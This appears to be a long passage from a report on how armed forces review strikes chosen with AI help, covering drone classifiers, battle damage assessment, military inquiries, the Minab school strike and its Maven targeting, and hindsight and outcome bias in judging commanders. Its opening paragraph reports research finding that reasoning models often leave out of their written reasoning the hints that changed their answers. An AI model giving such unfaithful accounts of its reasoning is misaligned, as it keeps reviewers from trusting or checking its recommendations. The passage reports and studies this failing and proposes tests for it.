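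Decision-support systems that use language models raise a related problem. The model can write out reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are another output of the model and may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examined this by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should not assume so without testing them.

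Tools that examine a model's internals are not yet a reliable substitute. Rachum and colleagues summarise two tests from 2026. In Pando, most of these tools did no better than questioning the model with the same budget. In AuditBench, tools that scored well on their own often failed to help an AI agent investigate another model. Rachum and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help someone repair broken software, but have published only the plan.

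A reviewer can test whether a language model's stated reasons affected its recommendation by removing the evidence it cited from the input. Suppose a model recommends striking a building and cites three intercepted phone calls. The reviewer runs the model 20 times with the calls and 20 times without them, since its answers may vary. If it recommends the strike 19 times with the calls and 18 times without them, the calls made little difference, even though the model cited them. The unit also has to keep what the model originally wrote, because if someone asks the model for its reasons a week later, it will generate a new answer.

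### Explanation or tested performance

If explanations are this unreliable, a commander might do better to ignore them and rely on test results. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. A commander could likewise use a drone that had performed well in tests, under the same conditions as those tests, without asking how the classifier recognises a truck. People who pick targets cannot always explain their choices accurately either.

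Judson and colleagues argue that the reason for a harmful act almost always matters when a court decides how severely to hold someone liable. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A test result gives the error rate but does not show whether a design that failed was careful or reckless. More immediately, the commander wants an explanation in order to know where the drone will make the same mistake again.

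The case for relying on tested performance is strong as long as the commander knows that the mission matches the tests, but an error puts that match in doubt. Suppose the classifier's 5 per cent error rate for trucks other than radar trucks came from a test with 200 of them. The ten errors could have been spread evenly, or six could have come from ten water trucks with filling pipes and four from the other 190 trucks. In the second case, the overall rate would be correct, but a commander who relied on it would badly underestimate the chance of error in a search box containing a road that water trucks used every day.

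An explanation is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. The one-input test suggested that the pipe affected the score, so the engineers could photograph 50 water trucks with pipes and 50 without, from the heights and angles at which the drone flies. If 30 of the trucks with pipes and one of those without score above 0.85, the commander knows one of the classifier's limits, even though nobody can say exactly how it combines the pixels. If the two groups score about the same, the explanation was probably wrong.

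## When the review becomes a formal investigation

Engineers may take weeks to photograph trucks and rerun the classifier, but the commander in the invented mission has to decide within days, perhaps hours, whether the unit can still review the strike on its own. The first sign of trouble will probably come from the battle damage assessment or from the village, not from the event log.

### The three phases of battle damage assessment

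American forces assess a strike in up to three phases, each drawing on more sources and taking longer than the last. Phase one covers physical damage. Analysts estimate whether the weapon hit, where it hit and what it visibly broke. They may have only the drone's video or one satellite image, and they often report within hours. Phase two covers functional damage. Analysts estimate whether the target can still do its job and how long repairs would take, which requires other intelligence, such as intercepted signals. In phase three, analysts at a national agency usually study how the damage affected the larger system the target belonged to, such as an air defence network.

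In the invented mission, the phase one results would look excellent because the weapon destroyed the vehicle the drone had chosen. Doubts might arise in phase two if the radar the unit was hunting kept transmitting, or if a sharper image showed a burst tank and no antenna. By phase three, analysts would notice that the strike had not weakened the enemy's air defences.

All three phases assess harm to the enemy, and American doctrine covers damage to civilians and their property in a separate assessment. A busy headquarters that ends its assessment after phase one will therefore count the water truck as a radar truck, and the drone's record will look better than it is.

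### Four kinds of inquiry

Once somebody suspects that a strike harmed the wrong people, American forces can open several kinds of inquiry:

| Inquiry | What sets it off | Who orders it | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm assessment | Information from any source that an American operation may have hurt civilians | The command responsible for the operation | More likely than not |
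| Administrative investigation | A commander's need to establish facts and often responsibility | A commander with authority over the unit | The greater weight of the evidence |
| Criminal investigation | Credible information that someone may have committed an offence, including a war crime | Military criminal investigators, often after a commander's report | Beyond reasonable doubt, for a conviction |
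| Safety investigation | An accident that killed or injured someone or damaged equipment | The armed service concerned | The investigators' judgement of the likeliest causes |

A Pentagon instruction issued in December 2023 sets the standard for civilian-harm assessments. Army Regulation 15-6 sets it for administrative investigations, and the other services have similar rules.

One strike can lead to several inquiries. If villagers report that the driver of the water truck died, the command should start a civilian-harm assessment. If the assessment confirms the death but doesn't explain it, a commander can appoint an officer to investigate under the Army's regulation. If this officer then finds a message in which someone warned that the road was full of civilian trucks, and evidence that the recipient ignored it, the case may be criminal. The officer should consult a lawyer before continuing,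 because American military law requires investigators to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them.

The standards of proof matter most when the evidence is mixed. If investigators think it 70 per cent likely that the supervisor recognised a water truck on his screen and told nobody, they can say so in an administrative report, but no court should convict him on that evidence. The standards also affect how to read a negative finding. Suppose a command receives ten reports of civilian deaths, each with a 40 per cent chance of being true. It will reject all ten because each is more likely false than true. On average, though, four will be true. The command should keep the rejected files, because ten weak reports about the same drone may point to a fault that no single report could establish.

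British law gives commanders less choice about whom to tell. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a commanding officer who learns of circumstances that would suggest to a reasonable person that someone under their command has committed a serious offence, such as a war crime, must make sure the service police know as soon as is reasonably practicable. American commanders must also report possible war crimes, but they have often begun with their own administrative inquiry when civilians died in combat. After a serious accident, Britain's Defence Safety Authority, which is outside the unit's chain of command, can convene a service inquiry to establish the facts and recommend changes without assigning blame.

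The British duty to refer a case to the police may still not cover the water truck. A wrong label from a classifier does not by itself suggest that anyone committed an offence, so a commanding officer could honestly conclude there was nothing to refer.

### Why safety investigators promise confidentiality

Suppose the supervisor was watching another drone's video when track 7 appeared. If he admits this to an officer who can recommend discipline, he may damage his career. If he keeps quiet, the next supervisor will also have two videos to watch. American safety investigators can therefore promise a witness that the armed forces will not use his statement to discipline him. Investigators in a separate legal investigation can use the same logs, wreckage and photographs, but they have to interview the witness themselves, and they make no such promise.

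In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* that the Freedom of Information Act did not oblige the Air Force to release confidential statements from an accident investigation. An Air Force pilot had sued the makers of his ejection equipment after a serious injury, and the makers had asked for the statements.

The US Air Force can extend the promise to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment. This could matter a great deal for autonomous systems, because an engineer at the manufacturer may be the only person who knows that the training data contained no water trucks with filling pipes. Without the promise, the company's lawyers would probably advise that engineer to say nothing.

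The promise of confidentiality covers only what a witness says, so a commander who learns the same fact from a screen recording can still act on it. It also means that families and outside critics may never see the frankest evidence. The armed forces accept this drawback because the safety investigation exists to prevent the next accident, and the legal investigation can produce a public account.

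A strike that kills civilians may not count as an accident under these rules, particularly if the weapon fired as designed at a target that matched its settings. The crew in the invented mission might then have no one they could speak to in confidence. Armed forces that want honest accounts of such errors have good reason to promise confidentiality in these cases too.

### The commander's duty when a machine surprises everyone

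Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges states to require their commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law of war by people under their control and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but a Pentagon directive requires American forces to report possible violations when they have credible information about them. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined either, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all reasonable measures within their power to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation.

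A drone cannot commit a crime as a subordinate can, so in the invented mission the duty concerns the choices of the commander and of the people who chose the settings, launched the drone and supervised it. Drone behavior that nobody expected is unlikely to be a war crime, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree, however, about when recklessness is enough.

The commander still has to report a possible violation before anyone knows whether the drone's behaviour could have been foreseen. The manufacturer's test results might mention problems with water trucks, or an operator in another unit might have complained about the same problems the month before. An inquiry would look for such warnings, so a commander who skips it because "nobody could have known" is assuming what the inquiry is supposed to find out.

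A commander also cannot claim to have been surprised by a second strike of the same kind. If the same drone goes back to the same road the next morning and kills another driver, investigators will ask what the commander did in between. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, which by then includes the first strike. The duty to prevent another such strike therefore begins well before the engineers have explained the score of 0.91.

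### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the death toll above 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

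People decided what to attack, and no autonomous weapon chose the school. Staff at U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, prepared their targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines more than 150 sources of data. Most public information about the American inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously, so it is closer to witness testimony than to findings.

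The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings on the ground. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with that classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Their account supports much of Kevin Baker's argument that people had failed to update a database.

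Bloomberg reported in June that at least one analyst had recorded the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. An investigator who searched only the records that the planners used would probably miss the analyst's note and might conclude that nobody had known about the changes.

### Reliance on Maven

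In the first detailed account of the error, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed people, drawing on former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that people had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but this is a guess, since nobody is known to have tested it. According to the article, staff who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

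The officials who later described the inquiry agreed that the underlying information was wrong, but said that some Centcom staff had also relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. The officials did not know why these staff expected the AI to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

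A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them.

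Both the officials and Palantir may be right. If Centcom staff thought Maven checked the age of the intelligence but Maven had no such function, the software could have worked as specified while nobody made the check. Investigators would then learn little from replaying the software, and more from reviewing the staff's training and asking each person which checks they thought Maven had already made.

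In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

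Blame depends heavily on whether the commanders saw a warning. A planner who expected Maven to flag old information and saw no flag was mistaken about the software, while a commander who saw a warning and went ahead took a known risk. Both may have happened, because the accounts seem to concern different people. If the databases record who opened an entry and which warnings appeared on the screen, investigators could settle much of this without relying on memory.

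### The civilian-harm staff

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed another check by dismantling most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, cutting a number of teams by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, according to people the Los Angeles Times interviewed. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up these units after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

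No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not required, but they had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, since the reviewers might have started from the same outdated entry. As an illustration of the workload, checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take one person about 21 eight-hour days, or ten people about two days.

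Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch's *iran us school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) argued that if the Minab strike relied on outdated information, that would suggest a breakdown in safeguards American forces had developed in recent years. These safeguards included using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving it. The organisation called on Congress to hold a hearing that would also cover the role of AI and automated systems in choosing targets.

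### The assessment phase that nobody ordered

Analysts finished the first two phases of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that phase three had not begun by early July. In this phase, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that skipping it after such a notable strike was unprecedented.

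A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace phase three. According to the official, the first review had shown that the case needed a thorough inquiry by a body outside Centcom with no ties to agencies that might have had a role in the strike. The official also said the two reviews could not run at the same time.

CNN's other sources disputed this. One said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that phase three could have supplied evidence without assigning fault. The same source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency's phase-three assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost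 his job.

The official's explanation is partly convincing, because the Defense Intelligence Agency has long maintained the military's main database of foreign facilities and might have been reviewing its own error. But the agency had already taken part in the earlier phases. Its possible conflict of interest was a good reason to keep it from judging fault, but a much weaker reason not to have anyone examine the images in full. The public evidence does not establish why the Pentagon left out phase three, because the sources on both sides are anonymous and the claim about damage control is about other people's motives.

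The dispute also affected ongoing strikes. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack, but according to CNN's sources, Centcom "locked down" what they learned and let only a handful of officers see it. The sources said this material could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

Keeping witnesses' accounts separate is a legitimate reason to restrict interviews, but a warning need not include testimony. Centcom could have told its planners to check the date of the last confirmed observation for every building on the target list, and to search for notes outside the main database, without naming a witness or saying who was at fault. It may have done something similar in private. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times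 that the new function had already caught some anomalies.

### The UN mission's findings

In September 2026, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe American forces had carried out the strike. The mission concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and amounted to a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the neighbouring compound.

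The mission judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was reckless, not just negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian object. It also said that American forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In published accounts, the officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry cited an old facility classification and did not mention a commander. Both explanations could be true, but an investigator would need to know which one persuaded the people who approved the strike.

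"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) transcribes a statement by the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, who said that its report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, photographs and information from experts. The mission also examined 75 documents from the Iranian government but had no access to Iran. This evidence had to support the whole report, most of which concerned Iran's violent suppression of protests. Hossain listed no American documents among the sources.

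Satellite images are strong evidence that the building was a recognisable school, but they cannot show what anyone at Centcom knew. The finding of recklessness is therefore harder to support than the finding that the building was civilian. CNN's report that warnings were bypassed would make recklessness more plausible if the Pentagon's records confirmed it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Ali. Even if he is right about the location, that does not make the school a lawful target.

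In a report that is not legally binding, the mission called on the United States to compensate the victims and on all parties to have alleged violations independently investigated (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

### Where the Pentagon's report is

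Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. The US official who spoke to CNN attributed the later delay to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon was still saying the investigation was under way.

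In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December. The House committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. That would leave a large loophole, because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of this report and other civilian-harm investigations.

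### When a command reviews itself

The Pentagon says a general from outside Centcom, whom it has not named, led the Minab investigation. This gave the investigator some independence from the people who planned the strike. But the findings went to Centcom, which conducted the strike and has held the report since April. Even with an independent investigator, an inquiry can therefore depend on the command under review to accept the findings, make them public and pass on the lessons.

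Independent investigators are harder to find for cases involving high-ranking officers, because Army rules normally require an investigating officer to be senior to anyone whose conduct is in question. A brigade can easily find a major from another unit to investigate a captain's drone crew, but very few officers outrank the head of Centcom.

A case from the day after Minab shows what can happen when investigators come from a command with a stake in the findings. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone that American radar did not detect hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. The Army examined whether commanders had prepared adequately, not whether an American autonomous system had made an error. The Associated Press obtained the Army's report on 2 December, and *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026)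 carries the AP's account.

The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties. Some sworn statements in its report are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. One soldier said that the bunker he used had no doors, that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war started, and that he knew of no air defence at the port. But Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics in the region, told investigators that the site had adequate bunkers with upgraded doors. The Army may have had good reasons to prefer Hinson's account, but it blacked out so much of the nearly 400-page report that outsiders cannot check.

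U.S. Army Central started this investigation, but it had also helped to put the soldiers at the port. The generals responsible for the port were carrying out orders from U.S. Army Central and Centcom. The Pentagon says the investigation ended in June, but U.S. Army Central's deputy commander led the briefings for the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*.

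The Army did not recommend discipline in the parts of its report that are open to review. A US official quoted in the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said that the investigators had looked for facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. They would have reconsidered their approach if they had discovered misconduct. But investigators are less likely to discover misconduct if they aren't looking for it, so the lack of disciplinary recommendations is weak evidence that nobody deserved discipline. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked for an outside investigation.

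In the water truck case, a reasonable arrangement would take very little effort. The commander who chose the search box should not appoint the investigator or approve the report. A higher headquarters could appoint an officer from another brigade, assign an engineer from outside the manufacturer to help, and send the findings to someone who had no part in approving the drone's settings. If that headquarters wrote the rules for lost links, it should pass the case to a higher level of command.

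## Judging a decision once its outcome is known

An officer from another brigade has no stake in the water truck case, but begins the review knowing that the drone hit the wrong vehicle. Hindsight bias will make the mistake look easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it happens to end badly, can count against the commander even if the officer estimates the original risk correctly.

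### How an outcome changes people's estimates

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made hindsight bias the subject of his doctoral thesis. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls the strong influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's book about the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Critics had blamed the American naval commander there, Husband Kimmel, for missing warning signs buried among irrelevant reports.

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003, reports his first experiments. In one, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending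 was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the ending. Across four events, students gave an outcome a higher chance when they believed it had happened in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

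The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. In one set of students, those who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who did not know the ending rated it at 4.28. In the invented mission, the intelligence folder might contain a dozen reports, including one on water deliveries that will look like an obvious warning after the strike.

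Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the estimates still rose by 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, the estimates rose by 8.7 points. A reviewer who asks what a commander should have foreseen faces much the same task.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, when participants believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A commander who says after the strike that he always had doubts about that road may therefore be sincere but wrong.

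Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021 with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that the original experiment may be hard to replicate. Researchers have since found hindsight bias with many other materials and in real settings, so the existence of the bias is better supported than Fischhoff's figures. Subtracting 10.8 points from a reviewer's estimate would therefore not be a reliable way to correct it.

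### When the odds are known

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether an outcome affects how people judge a decision even when they already know the odds. They gave 20 American undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions with the probabilities stated. In one, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

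In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated decisions that ended well 0.70 higher on average across seven pairs of cases. They gave both versions of a case the same rating in 46 per cent of the comparisons, partly because they saw both and some remembered their earlier answers. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted, and seven said no. Four said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

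A later experiment with 40 students used simple bets. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 9.3 if they learned that the gamble would have won, and at 15.1 if it would have lost. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who calls off an attack on a doubtful vehicle may get a worse review if the vehicle turns out to have been a radar truck, although he could not have known that at the time.

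*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. Outcomes again affected the ratings, so the finding is more secure than it was with only the first experiment's 20 students.

Baron and Hershey did not conclude that reviewers should always disregard outcomes. The students in their study knew everything the decision maker knew, but a real reviewer usually doesn't. If the commander had information or doubts that never reached the file, a bad result is a fair clue that something was wrong with the decision, but people give it too much weight.

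### Officers and legal experts

Military training does not remove the effect of a known outcome on how people judge a decision. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers of the Israel Defense Forces four versions of the same case. The decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what Lipshitz considered right in the circumstances, and each choice succeeded in one version and failed in another. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought better of the people who made them.

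Lipshitz's officers also believed that the successful decisions came from a better process, although the process described was the same. This is worrying because reviewers often defend their findings by saying that they judged how the commander decided, not what happened. The officers probably thought they were doing the same. The study is a poor guide to whether a good decision protects the person who made it, because the "right" choice meant breaking an order, and some officers would have disliked it for that reason. This doesn't affect the comparison between success and failure.

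Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, followed this up by giving officers six versions of two military cases. Bad outcomes influenced the officers more than good ones did. Lipshitz and Barak had also expected outcomes to matter less when it was clear what the decision maker ought to do. This held only for what officers said they would do in the same position, not for how they judged the decision. Writing clearer rules may therefore not make an army's reviews fairer.

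Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, found a general tendency towards outcome bias, which expertise reduced somewhat. They based one of their cases on a September 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan (Furze, 2019, *How do you judge tough military decisions?*). German forces called in an American jet, which bombed two stolen fuel trucks stuck on a river bank. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. German prosecutors cleared the two officers who had called for the strike because they found that neither had known civilians were there.

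Broude and Levy told some participants that an attack had killed civilians and others that it had not, and kept everything else the same. Most participants were more inclined to call the attack unlawful if they were told civilians had died. Knowing the outcome influenced Australian officers less than students in Melbourne, and it influenced Israeli students with combat experience least. The groups also differed in ways other than experience, so this is only moderate evidence that serving in the field makes people fairer reviewers. Levy warned against simply handing such cases to experienced officers, who can be overconfident.

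Reviewers may reach different verdicts for reasons other than knowing the outcome. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested judgements of proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they surveyed laypeople, 234 military officers, and 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries. They checked whether people with the same expertise agreed with each other, responded to the facts that ought to matter, and resisted bias.

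The academics and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the relevant facts, but they disagreed widely on how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about these results, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance. In a review, a verdict of "disproportionate" may therefore reflect the investigator's personal threshold as much as the commander's conduct. Experts could still agree on extreme cases, so not every verdict is arbitrary.

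### The reasonable commander

International law is meant to judge a decision without regard to its outcome. The usual starting point is the Rendulic ruling of 1948. In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and expected Soviet troops to pursue him. He ordered his forces to evacuate the population and destroy housing and anything else the Soviets could use. The pursuit did not come. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in retrospect. It acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary from the facts as they appeared to him, but convicted him of other crimes.

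Honest belief alone would be a weak test, since a commander who never read the intelligence could honestly believe almost anything. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty, goes further by requiring those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

Several states made declarations about this when they ratified the protocol. Germany declared in 1991 that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time, not in hindsight. Austria had declared in 1982 that the judgment depends on the information "actually available" to the commander. Canada and Britain used the words "reasonably available". The difference matters to a reviewer because a report about water deliveries that the commander's staff could have opened in five minutes would be reasonably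 available even if nobody opened it.

In 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal combined these ideas in its judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It held that an attack was disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The 2004 British manual on the law of armed conflict uses much the same wording as Britain's declaration. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also judges decisions by the information available at the time. Under its July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that a person or object is civilian unless that information indicates otherwise. A commander who had no information about most of the vehicles in a search box could not use that ignorance as an excuse under this rule.

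An outcome can still be evidence under this standard. *The conduct of hostilities attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) argues that the results of an attack may help show whether it was lawful, but should rarely settle the matter. If an attack on a building kills twenty civilians, investigators have good reason to ask what the commander knew about who was inside, but the deaths alone do not show what the commander knew.

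The same standard applies to strikes that software recommends. According to The Cove, American, British and NATO policies describe human control in different words but all rest on the same law and the same reasonable commander test. Published Australian doctrine does not yet explain how to apply the test to an AI recommendation from an ally.

For an autonomous weapon, the relevant information includes facts about the machine. A reasonable commander should know roughly how often the weapon makes mistakes, in what surroundings the manufacturer tested it, and what it does when its communications link fails, but does not need to understand how its classifier combines pixels. If the manufacturer never told the army that the classifier misidentified water trucks, the commander could not have known, but if the warning was on page 3 of the operating instructions, a reviewer can fairly ask why nobody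 in the unit acted on it.

### Which vehicles the commander had reason to expect

The same classifier picks out more wrong vehicles in a busy search box than in a quiet one, as the earlier example with two and then twenty other trucks showed. Suppose it flags (scores at 0.85 or above) 90 per cent of radar trucks and 2 per cent of other vehicles. The 2 per cent is lower than the earlier 5 per cent because the earlier rate covered only trucks, and cars are harder to mistake for a radar.

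If one vehicle in ten is a radar truck, then 1,000 vehicles include 100 radar trucks and 900 others. The classifier flags 90 of the radar trucks and 18 of the others, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is a radar truck is 90/108, or 83 per cent. If only one vehicle in 50 is a radar truck, 1,000 vehicles include 20 radar trucks and 980 others. The classifier flags 18 of the radar trucks and, on average, 19.6 of the others, so the probability falls to 48 per cent.

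Reviewers therefore need to find out which mix the commander had reason to expect. Suppose the intelligence report placed two radar trucks in the box. The first mix was the right one to plan for if the box normally held 20 vehicles, and the second if it normally held 100. The commander could have got the usual number of vehicles from a satellite image, an earlier drone flight or a local liaison officer, and needed no knowledge of AI to ask for it.

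Reviewers should judge a commander on the mix of vehicles he had good reason to expect, even if the actual mix was different. Suppose the box normally held 20 vehicles, but a closed bridge sent another 80 along the road that morning. Reviewers should judge him on 83 per cent, even though the true figure was 48, unless he knew about the bridge when he launched.

Reviewers also have to decide whether 83 per cent was good enough. The treaty does not specify a percentage. A one in six chance of hitting the wrong vehicle may be far too high beside a village, and some people would reject it anywhere. Others might accept it in an empty desert if the radar was guiding missiles at aircraft. The experts in De Wijze and colleagues' study might well disagree on this sort of question, so the commander's superiors should ideally settle it before the mission.

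For the sake of the example, assume that launching at 83 per cent is sound and launching at 48 per cent is not. In 80 per cent of launches, the commander correctly relies on the first mix. In the other 20 per cent, the second mix applies and the commander wrongly ignores it. If every launch ends in a strike on one flagged vehicle, 1,000 launches would on average turn out like this:

| Launch decision | Radar truck hit | Wrong vehicle hit | Total |
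|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 667 | 133 | 800 |
| Poor | 96 | 104 | 200 |
| Total | 763 | 237 | 1,000 |

A wrong hit raises the chance that the decision was poor from 20 per cent to 104/237, or about 44 per cent. The wrong hit is evidence against the commander, but on these figures the decision was still more likely sound than poor. An army that punished the commander after every wrong hit would punish 133 commanders who had decided well, and leave alone 96 who had decided badly but hit a radar truck.

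The 44 per cent figure depends on how carefully the unit normally plans. If only 5 per cent of its launch decisions were poor, the chance that the decision behind a wrong hit was poor would be about 14 per cent. If half of them were poor, it would be about 76 per cent. Reviewers of a single strike rarely know this rate, but they can roughly estimate it from how the unit prepared its other missions.

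These percentages are a starting point, and reviewers should soon replace them with evidence from the case. If the file shows that the commander asked for a traffic count and was told 20, it hardly matters how often other commanders forget to ask.

### Does this excuse haste?

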